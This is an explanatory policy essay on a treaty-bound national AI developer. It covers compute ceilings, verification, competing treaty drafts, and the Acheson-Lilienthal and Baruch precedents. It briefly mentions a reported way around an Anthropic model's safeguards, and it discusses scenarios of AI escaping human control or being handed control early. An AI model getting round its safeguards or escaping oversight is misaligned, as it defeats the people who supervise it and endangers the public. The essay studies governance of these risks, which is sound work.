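# A Single National AI Developer Bound by Treaty: Legal Form, Ratification, Verification and the Inclusion of China and Russia

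## What a treaty-bound national developer would be

A treaty-bound national developer is an organisation that a state owns or controls, that works within limits set by an international treaty, and that is the only one in its country allowed to build the most advanced AI. No state has one today. The idea combines two proposals that people usually make separately. The first is that a government should move the development of very powerful AI from competing companies into one organisation. The second is that rival governments, above all the United States and China, should agree on how far that development may go. Supporters of both proposals worry that AI may escape human control, and that a race to build it first may push states into carelessness or war.

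Suppose that the United States passed a law allowing only one body, a National Laboratory, to train AI models above a certain size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling their existing models and building smaller ones. Suppose also that the United States had joined a treaty that limited the size of the Laboratory's training runs and required the country to admit inspectors. Anyone in the United States could then train a model below the size set by US law, only the Laboratory could train one between that size and the treaty limit, and nobody could train one above the limit.

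*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a project close to the domestic half of this example. In its scenario, the US government brings all development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking, into one project under its direct control. The paper takes no position on whether that would be wise. It gives the project a board that can refuse permission for a new training run, danger thresholds at which work must stop, and a unit that develops ways to verify limits on AI in case there is an international agreement. These features would prepare the project for a treaty, although the scenario does not place it under one.

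For the treaty half, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition that halts the advance of AI. The draft has an upper line but no Laboratory. That line applies to companies and public bodies alike, and it is so low that a national developer would have no frontier work to do. The running example needs a gap between the two lines, and the question of how wide to make it did not arise in either paper.

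### What the two lines would measure

AI models are made by training, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Drafters of AI rules like this measure because total compute is "a key determinant of model capabilities" (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025) and because a government can count chips more easily than it can judge how capable a finished model is.

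The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, allows those between 10²² and 10²⁴ with approval and monitoring, and does not restrict smaller runs. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would already be over the limit. From 2023 until January 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, a US executive order used a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP, and only required companies to report on models above it.

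A fixed ceiling would restrict less over time, though, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year, so a capability that takes C operations today would take C/3ᵗ after t years. A model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would need 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, about 1.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and about 4.4 × 10²³ a year after that, when it would fit well under the ceiling. This is why their draft restricts research into algorithms as well as large training runs. In the running example, the treaty would have to either lower its upper line over time or regulate the Laboratory's research.

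Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Which systems qualify changes as AI improves, so a law that gives one body a monopoly on frontier AI needs a test for what the monopoly covers. Compute is one such test. The US government has chosen another for a voluntary scheme. Under the June 2026 executive order in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A classified test may work for a government dealing with its own companies, but it would be hard to write into a treaty with China, whose inspectors would want to know what the test measured.

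Superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Treaty proposals use the word in this sense, but its official meaning in the United States is unsettled. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which repeats the existing legal definition of AI as, roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call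 AI ‘super intelligence’*. Until the wording is settled, an American promise to limit "Super Intelligence" could cover almost all such software, or only a kind of system that nobody has yet built.

### One state alone, rivals in parallel, or a shared laboratory

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. After signing a treaty, a state usually still has to ratify it, which means confirming to the other states that it accepts the treaty, usually after approval at home. The treaty becomes binding at its entry into force, often after a set number of states have ratified it. Verification is how each party gains confidence that the others are keeping the rules. It includes checks at declared facilities, which are the data centres and laboratories that a state has reported and opened to inspection. It also includes the harder task of looking for undeclared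 development, which is restricted work at sites or by bodies that the state has not disclosed.

The phrase "one developer under international limits" could describe quite different arrangements. In the weakest, a state binds only its own developer. The United States could set up the Laboratory, cap its training runs and promise to respect the cap, perhaps even in a treaty with friendly states that build no frontier AI. China would have promised nothing, so the cap would restrain only the United States. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause.

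A government in that position would be tempted to drop the cap and use its concentrated effort to race. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers what could happen if the United States put large national resources into racing China, and finds no easy outcome. The United States might win a decisive advantage and impose its will on everyone else. It might hand control early to AI systems that do not share human aims. China might foresee either outcome and escalate, at worst to a world war. Or the two countries might still reach a deal, but later and with more difficulty.

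If the rivals accept the same treaty, the United States has its Laboratory, China has a counterpart, and perhaps Russia has a third, all under one ceiling and open to the same checks. Each state keeps its own models and scientists, and holds back only if the others do. This parallel form is the natural candidate for governing AI between states that distrust each other, because it restrains rivals without requiring them to merge their most sensitive work. However, Scher and colleagues expect that a US-China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

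Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, doubt that rivals would accept limits of this sort at all. When the United States and Russia agreed in the New START treaty to cut their nuclear missile launchers, each could spend the savings on something its people wanted more. They argue that AI offers no such trade, because the frontier model with military uses also speeds up science and cures diseases, and a state that gave up the model would lose those benefits too. They propose that the United States and China pool their best talent in one laboratory, for example by merging OpenAI and DeepSeek. The laboratory would train one base model, adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and leave the two states with roughly equal computing power to run them.

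Their objection is a good one against a complete halt, but it has less force against a ceiling high enough to leave each national developer useful work. Even the halt that Scher and colleagues propose keeps existing AI in use. A shared laboratory also doesn't remove the problem of trust. Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to share models because either state could build a better one in secret, but either state could also do that while its scientists worked at the joint lab. They reply that the joint lab would have the best people and the most chips, and so would stay ahead of any secret rival. Both governments would have to keep funding the lab well enough to maintain that lead, and keep believing that it was ahead.

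Other schemes for joint ownership leave out the main rival, China. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training in a common public-private project, while a wider regime denies advanced chips to states that fail to regulate. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that would build frontier models partly to protect their own sovereignty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* calls for a joint project that holds at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at the dangerous moments, and that prevents any single country from controlling superintelligence. Such projects might spread power among their members, but to China,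 a laboratory that America shares with its allies looks much like an American one, and China is still under no obligation.

A treaty can also do without national developers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US-China deal under which dozens of companies in several countries reach the frontier and advance slowly, with all their AI research public. How tightly to limit AI and how many developers to allow are separate choices, so anyone who wants one developer per state has to show what concentrating development adds.

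### Owning a developer and controlling it

State ownership of a developer concerns its shares and profits, while state control concerns decisions about who can start a training run, who may hold the finished model, and when the public gets it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that talk of nationalization, the transfer of a company to state ownership, tends to obscure the question of control, and that seizing a company is only the extreme end of a wide range of state control.

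Reporting duties like those of 2023 are near the other end of the range, and the order in the Federal Register is lighter still. Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the text rules out reading this as authority for compulsory licences. The Cairo Review outlines how control could tighten from there. The government might first gain a say over particular training runs and releases, and later run classified projects and direct computing power inside firms that remain private. In the review's outline, a takeover would be expected only if that failed, or in a crisis. Where government stakes in AI companies fall on the range would depend on the powers that came with the shares.

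The review's best evidence that a government can exert control over a developer without owning it comes from 2026, when the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a reported way around its safeguards. Chinese authorities have more means of control, including model registration, data rules, the allocation of computing power and party channels, so they have less need to seize laboratories. The review calls this "state steering". According to the review, a blunt takeover could also drive away a Chinese laboratory's best researchers and slow its work. The same risk may apply to any plan that starts by merging all developers into one body.

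For a treaty, control matters more than ownership. The other parties want to know that the United States can halt a run at the Laboratory, prevent anyone else from starting one, and give inspectors access. A private company under a strict enough licence could meet these requirements. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government could create a single project without nationalizing any company, by using its emergency supply powers to claim so much computing power that others could not train frontier models, though whether those powers extend that far is disputed. Even full ownership does not guarantee control, because managers of a state laboratory who understand the work far better than the ministry does can still act independently of it.

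### The position in December 2026

The leading American developers are private companies that compete with one another. Robles (2026) reported in September, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, that the administration prefers working with them to regulating them. President Trump has since staffed a Super Intelligence Force with four senior officials, but it has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. China also has competing private and quasi-private firms, spread across Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. Neither country therefore has a national developer. To create one, either would have to merge its strongest companies or bar all but one of them from frontier development.

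Stan also notes that Europe ratified a treaty on AI in May, but no binding agreement limits how powerful a frontier model a state or company may train. The United States and China have not gone beyond the idea of a dialogue. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

For parallel national developers to govern AI between rivals, four conditions would have to hold:

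1. Each state can bind its developer. A treaty puts duties on states, so the United States must be able to turn its promise into rules that the Laboratory obeys, and must keep every other American developer below the lower line.
2. The states can ratify the treaty. If a president signs and then cannot win approval at home, the Laboratory is as free as it was before.
3. Each party can check the others. Inspectors at the Laboratory achieve little if the real work has moved to a site that nobody declared.
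4. Rivals have reason to join and to stay. A state that believes it is winning the race must still prefer the treaty, and must go on preferring it when its own scientists report that the next breakthrough lies just above the ceiling.

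## What proposed AI agreements would require of states

Most proposed AI agreements were not written with national developers in mind. Some would halt frontier development everywhere, others would let private companies continue under rules that every state enforces, and others would have several countries build the technology together. A treaty for the National Laboratory in the running example would still have to borrow from these proposals, because they contain the most detailed answers so far to questions such as who sets the ceiling and what happens to a country that refuses it.

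### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft agreement comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They think nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, and that development should stop until somebody does. Their 2025 draft has fifteen articles with commentary, and the conference version they published in July 2026 keeps the same framework.

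Every state that joins the draft agreement would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test whether a model meets this definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The parties therefore do not have to agree on whether a particular model is superintelligent.

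The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training for models that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so governments could not recall them but could limit how much people improve them.

New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present at the site. The developer would have to submit its training code, open its training data to supervised inspection, and use only methods on an approved list. These rules would apply to every party, so if Brazil joined, a university there would need American and Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model.

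The same two states, the United States and China, run the agreement as a whole. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts only when both agree. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body below the Council. The head of that body may change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other parties can suggest amendments, which the Council is free to ignore, and the Council's own amendments take effect without anyone else's consent. Scher and colleagues leave open whether other powers would get a seat. They expect militarily or economically powerful states to join only if the terms suit those states.

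Limits on training would mean little if people could gather enough chips in private. The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days of entry into force, each state must bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. The number 16 fits the training limits. Under favourable conditions such a cluster performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it reaches the lower threshold in

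10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or a little over a week. The upper threshold takes a hundred times as long, about two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do a medium-sized run without permission, but would need great patience to do a prohibited one.

Owners would keep their chips under this scheme. Large private data centres could stay where they are, and owners of small clusters could still use their chips remotely after moving them to a monitored site. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards and would normally refuse sales to states outside the agreement. The Council could also cap yearly production, so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

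The research limits would affect more of ordinary scientific work. They cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research partly because a single invention can improve AI faster than the average rate of progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At a threefold improvement each year, that equals about 1.8 years of progress (3¹·⁸ ≈ 7.2).

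Each state would need an agency with power to punish people who did prohibited research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. The nearest American precedent is the law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates the right to free speech.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. They sketch a route in six stages, which they offer as one possible scenario:

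1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems.
2. The two governments tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems and the location of their data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and try out ways of checking them.
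4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on its social and political dangers.
6. The world introduces superintelligence with the solutions they have found.

The second stage may be the most useful part of the draft for the National Laboratory. Two states can notify each other of training runs without agreeing on a ceiling, and a national developer could start giving notice as soon as it existed.

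However, a treaty that began with declarations might need stricter terms than the draft's by its fourth stage. The draft controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of old ones, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to do much of the research towards superintelligence themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Scher and colleagues warn that a later agreement would have to police the use of models too, with more invasive checks.

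### Other versions of a prohibition

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a separate draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same compute thresholds as the MIRI draft and much of the same wording, but it gives power to many more states. Every party has one vote in a yearly conference. A fifteen-member council runs a new International Superintelligence Agency. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have permanent seats on the council, and other countries are elected to the remaining ten. Most decisions take a simple majority, and no state has a veto. Even with every member present, eight votes could raise a compute threshold over the objections of both the United States and China.

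Approval of training runs also works differently. A run may go ahead if the agency has neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days. The agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas the MIRI draft shares all of it with the American and Chinese governments. Majority rule is fairer to smaller states, but the leading AI powers seem very unlikely to let others outvote them on this subject. The two-member Council avoids that problem, but any serious quarrel between its members would leave it unable to act.

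ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wants a narrower ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), calls on the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international prohibition. Each party would stop development on its own territory. Together the parties would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider who tried to build it.

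Miotti argues that governments could enforce such a ban because the industry has few suppliers and its buildings are easy to see. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines it needs. The Federation of American Scientists has followed the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images. These facts support the claim that states could find a large project. States would still need a way to judge when a project had come too close to superintelligence, and Miotti proposes neither a compute limit nor a body to decide. The ban would leave the Laboratory plenty of frontier work, but its managers would not know where the permitted work ended.

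### Companies under common rules

Under some proposals, companies would keep building frontier AI and states would be answerable for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, September 2024) describes four institutions that could grow out of one another. The first is national regulation, which would require companies to give notice of their largest training runs, later to submit risk assessments and perhaps obtain permission, and eventually to pass independent tests before releasing a model. An International AI Agency would then align the national rules and monitor whether states and companies followed them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites.

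Belfield's third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would pressure states to comply. Its members would refuse to export the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could not escape this pressure by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years. The fourth institution is the joint project with American allies, discussed next. A regulator could refuse a dangerous training run, but none of the four institutions sets a fixed ceiling, so a company that satisfied the regulator could train a model of any size.

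The pressure depends on states being unable to make the chips themselves. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, away from having its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues noted a year later that an emerging Chinese industry already produced some notable AI chips, so an embargo may have less effect on China than on any other state. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency in any case, because of its hostility to the export controls, its general rivalry with the United States, and Western fears of espionage.

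*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes the fullest case for leaving AI to private companies. One or several companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide, including rivals, could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from developing more advanced models. It would also promise not to nationalize them, ideally in laws and treaties. In one illustration, a single American company sells shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and no country may own more than about 20 per cent.

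Bostrom's main objection to nationalization is that it excludes almost everybody from ownership. The United States has 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8 per cent. Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If Americans shared the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. For company shares worldwide, Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, ownership of a US state project would be more unequal than ownership of shares, which is already very unequal. If China added its own national developer, nearly four fifths of humanity would still own no part of either.

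Owning shares, however, gives only weak influence. Bostrom notes that three asset managers cast about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Shares would also be little comfort to a Chinese investor if Washington restricted exports of the best models, which Bostrom admits it might do. Bostrom claims only that a rival with a stake would have somewhat less reason to race than one facing an American state monopoly, not that shares would persuade China to abandon its own projects today. The model could also be combined with an arms control treaty. A promise never to nationalize would rule out a state-owned Laboratory but still allow strict state control of a private one.

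### Joint projects

Belfield's fourth institution, the project shared with American allies, would also include the main Western AI companies. Its model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get access according to what they pay. The United States would make the decisions after consulting the others. Allies and companies could leave if they disliked those decisions, which would give them some influence without a vote.

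Belfield ranks this allied project against private companies and a purely national project on seven tests. The national project comes first on security, because a state can impose strict vetting and secrecy. It comes last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, because other countries would fear it and its own government might use it to undermine democracy. The allied project comes first on five tests and last on feasibility. These are one author's judgements about projects not governed by a treaty. Rivals might fear a national developer less if they could inspect it, but the worry about misuse at home would remain.

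William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has drafted a plain-English treaty for a similar project, modelled on the satellite organisation INTELSAT. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with its approval and under oversight to ensure they could not do much to automate AI research.

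The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that kept the rules would share 10 per cent, and later buyers could take the remaining 23. Votes would follow equity, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone, and nothing could pass without it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass them.

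MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves this out. The omission could matter because companies may buy equity but do not get votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the remaining equity counted, the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent, and the United States could take even the major decisions alone. A final text would need to close this gap for the other founders to be a real check.

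Of all these plans, MacAskill's is the most similar to the running example. It gives one body a monopoly above a compute threshold, as US law would give the Laboratory. But it sets no upper limit for that body, which MacAskill expects to build superintelligence eventually. China could join, but not as a founder. States outside the project that stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. States that continued training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

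Goldstein and Salib instead make China an equal partner from the start. They propose a joint laboratory, reasoning that a model is software and costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country shares its model, the other can catch up at once, so neither gains a decisive military advantage. Because the copies are of little use without chips to run them, the two states would also divide the computing power. Goldstein and Salib set no limit on how capable the models may become, and they do not explain how the two governments would settle a disagreement inside the laboratory. Belfield considers a US-China project neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has too many military uses and the risk of theft is too high.

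### What a national developer would add

| Proposal | Who may build frontier AI | Parties | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody, apart from authorised exceptions | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | China has equal control with the United States |
| If Anyone Builds It | Nobody, apart from authorised exceptions | All willing states | China and Russia have permanent council seats |
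| Miotti | Any number of developers, short of superintelligence | The United States and other willing states | They join, or face sanctions if they try to build superintelligence |
| Belfield, regulation and chip controls | Perhaps five to ten large companies | Mainly the United States and its allies | China probably stays outside, without the best chips |
| Belfield, allied partnership | One joint project | The United States and its allies | Outsiders, with agreements possible later |
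| Forethought | One joint project, through hired companies | Nine founders and later members | China may join, but not as a founder |
| Goldstein and Salib | One leading joint laboratory, with no ban on others | The United States and China | China is an equal partner |
| Bostrom | One or several companies | No treaty needed, though one could be added | They may buy shares |

None of these proposals requires a national developer, since states could meet their obligations by regulating companies, as they do with chemical plants or nuclear power stations. A national developer could still be of some use under most of them.

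Under the MIRI draft, a single national developer would have almost nothing to do at first. The technical body may authorise exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work it considers safe, such as safety evaluations and medical technology, and the national developer could be the only body in its country allowed to apply for them. It could have a larger role when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions might be a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Separate national developers under one ceiling would be a looser version of this idea for states unwilling to share a project.

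A ban on superintelligence alone, like Miotti's, would benefit more from having a single national developer. Such a ban has no exact line, so somebody has to judge case by case how close a system is to superintelligence. A government could do this more easily with one developer whose work it already supervised than with several competitors that each had reasons to get closer to the limit. Belfield's regime would be more secure with a single developer, for the same reason that the national project ranked first for security, but it would lose some of the protection against abuse that comes from keeping the regulator and the developer separate.

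A national developer would partly substitute for the joint projects. If China refused to join MacAskill's project as a junior member, it might accept a treaty that let it keep its own developer under the same ceiling as the American one, but the checks that the other founders place on Washington would be lost. The US-China laboratory would keep its shared base model, and a national developer could serve as the trusted body that each country would still need to adapt, guard and run its own version. Bostrom's proposal would gain least, since its purpose is to spread ownership beyond any one state.

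### The objection that only the scrupulous would be bound

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should accept no binding limits on its AI industry. The country leads the world in AI, and they regard that lead as part of its national security, so they think a treaty would hurt it more than any other country. They expect that authoritarian states would not comply, because governments cheat when they feel threatened, and that inspectors could catch them only with access to models, data and code that no rival is likely to grant. In their view, the United States would slow down while others caught up or overtook it.

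As evidence about China, they cite its refusal to sign even a non-binding blueprint on the military use of AI. Some evidence on the other side, which Scher and colleagues mention, is that the United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. But neither country had to accept inspections or give up anything it was building, so the agreement shows little about how China would behave under a limit on training.

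Defenders of a treaty concede much of the objection. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, and they agree that a halt would fail if only cautious countries stopped. Their draft therefore seeks to cover every country, relies on each side's intelligence services as well as inspectors, and allows force as a last resort. They think the lead is worth giving up because uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, far above the risk governments accept from nuclear power.

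Miotti adds that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless too, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built them as well. The world has survived those failures, though Scher and colleagues doubt that it would survive even one with superintelligence. By their reasoning, an AI treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

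Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. McBride and Thierer think the fears about democracy and weapons of mass destruction are overblown. On that view, the United States would give up a lot for very little even if everyone kept the treaty. Better inspections would address their worry about cheating but would not persuade them that the treaty is worthwhile.

The height of the ceiling also affects how much the United States would lose. If it were well above the present frontier, the American Laboratory could keep its lead until it reached the ceiling, and would then have to wait while its Chinese counterpart caught up. McBride and Thierer would consider that a defeat, but Goldstein and Salib would welcome it, because a country that is permanently falling behind may attack while it still can.

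## Whether one state-run developer makes agreement easier

Nobody seems to have published the full argument that having one developer per state makes a treaty easier to reach or to keep. Its five steps appear separately in writing on centralized AI projects and on arms control.

A single state-run developer would simplify enforcement, but by less than it first appears. Washington would have to hold one laboratory under the treaty's ceiling instead of, say, five companies, and Chinese inspectors would have one set of managers to question. However, the five companies would still run huge data centres to serve their customers, and somebody would have to check that they weren't also using the chips there to train models above the lower limit in US law.

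Next, companies that compete have a reason to train their next model before they know how to control it, while a single developer has no domestic competitor to fear. A government can also tell its own laboratory to stop this afternoon, whereas a company might go to court. (Ownership isn't essential here, as the government's restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed.)

A single state-run developer would also make responsibility for violations clearer. If inspectors discovered a training run above the ceiling in a private data centre in Texas, the US government could say that the company had deceived it, and China would have to decide whether to believe that. The US government could not make that excuse for its own Laboratory. But honest mistakes would become more dangerous, because an engineer's error at the Laboratory would look like American policy.

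If only one body in each country may do frontier work, any other frontier project breaks the rules, and inspectors who found one would not have to establish how large its model was going to be or what it was for. This works only if the treaty itself names the Laboratory as the sole lawful operator. If the monopoly rested on American law alone, a second project below the treaty ceiling would be a matter for American courts, and China would have no claim under the treaty.

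### The "red light" of 1946

The idea comes from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how the world might control atomic energy, and the report was their answer.

The consultants decided unanimously that their first plan, a ban on atomic bombs enforced by inspectors, would fail if inspection was the main safeguard. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve much the same steps, so a state could do most of the work toward a bomb lawfully, and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to understand the work as well as the people doing it, and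 few people that able would want a job looking for bad faith.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous activities away from states and giving them to an international authority, which would own the uranium, dig the mines and run the dangerous reactors. If anyone else opened a mine, that would be a "red light", and other states could act without waiting to see what happened to the ore.

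Like uranium enrichment, training a large AI model can serve peaceful or harmful purposes, since the same run can produce a tool for drug research or for cyberattacks. Under a sole-operator rule, inspectors do not have to determine a run's purpose. However, the analogy is weaker for materials. Barnard and colleagues could base controls on uranium because it is the only natural material that sustains a chain reaction, and they saw no prospect of anyone extracting atomic energy from clay. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but better algorithms keep reducing the number a developer needs.

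The other, more serious weakness is that the sole operator in the consultants' plan was international. They chose an international operator because they thought rivalry between national operators would defeat any system of inspection. With national developers, the existence of a second American project would itself be evidence of a violation if somebody found it, but a breach of the ceiling at the Laboratory's own declared site would not be as evident. Inspectors there would have to watch a lawful operator for signs of unlawful work, a job the consultants thought inspection could not do alone.

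National developers might help with another of the consultants' worries, that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise new methods. If both countries had a frontier laboratory, each could supply inspectors who knew what to look for, but each would also be giving the other's best scientists access to its most secret building.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a version of the scheme to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority and the warning signal, which was "visible operation by others than the Authority". Baruch added punishments that states would fix in advance, and insisted that no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. He reasoned that a state that seized one of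 the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for debate.

The United States proposed to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order. Five days after the US proposal, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, as the US ambassador in Moscow reported to Washington (Smith, 1946).

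Soviet leaders accepted some form of inspection, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's archive. They show that a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all checks. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Meanwhile Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, was attacking the Baruch Plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly.

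The Commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none on 31 December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan.

Better drafting would probably not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center, Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given the programme up, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. The Department of Energy notes in its history that the United States kept expanding its arsenal. The sole-operator rule was never tried because both governments already valued the weapon more than the agreement.

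Allowing each country its own national developer would require less of a rival than the Baruch Plan did. China could keep developing AI up to the agreed ceiling, whereas the Soviet Union would have had to stop developing nuclear weapons while the United States still had the only bombs.

### Five companies or one laboratory

The argument from fewer actors can be put in numbers. Suppose that each of five companies has a 5 per cent chance of breaching the treaty in some period, and that the chances are independent, so that a breach at one company makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely. The 5 per cent is invented for illustration. The state stays compliant only if all five companies do, and the probability of that is

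0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774, or about 77 per cent.

The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 23 per cent. A single developer does better if its own chance of breach is below that figure. It could be more than four times as likely to break the rules as any one of the companies and still leave the state no worse off. On these assumptions, the case for one developer looks very strong.

The argument for a single developer weakens if breaches are weighted by size. Suppose each of five companies has a fifth of the country's frontier computing power and a 5 per cent chance of breaching the treaty. The expected share of computing power involved in a breach is then 5 × 5% × 20%, or 5 per cent. Because the Laboratory would hold all of the computing power, it does better by this measure only if its own chance of breach is below 5 per cent. Whether to weight breaches by size depends on whether one small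 breach would cause a disaster or destroy the treaty.

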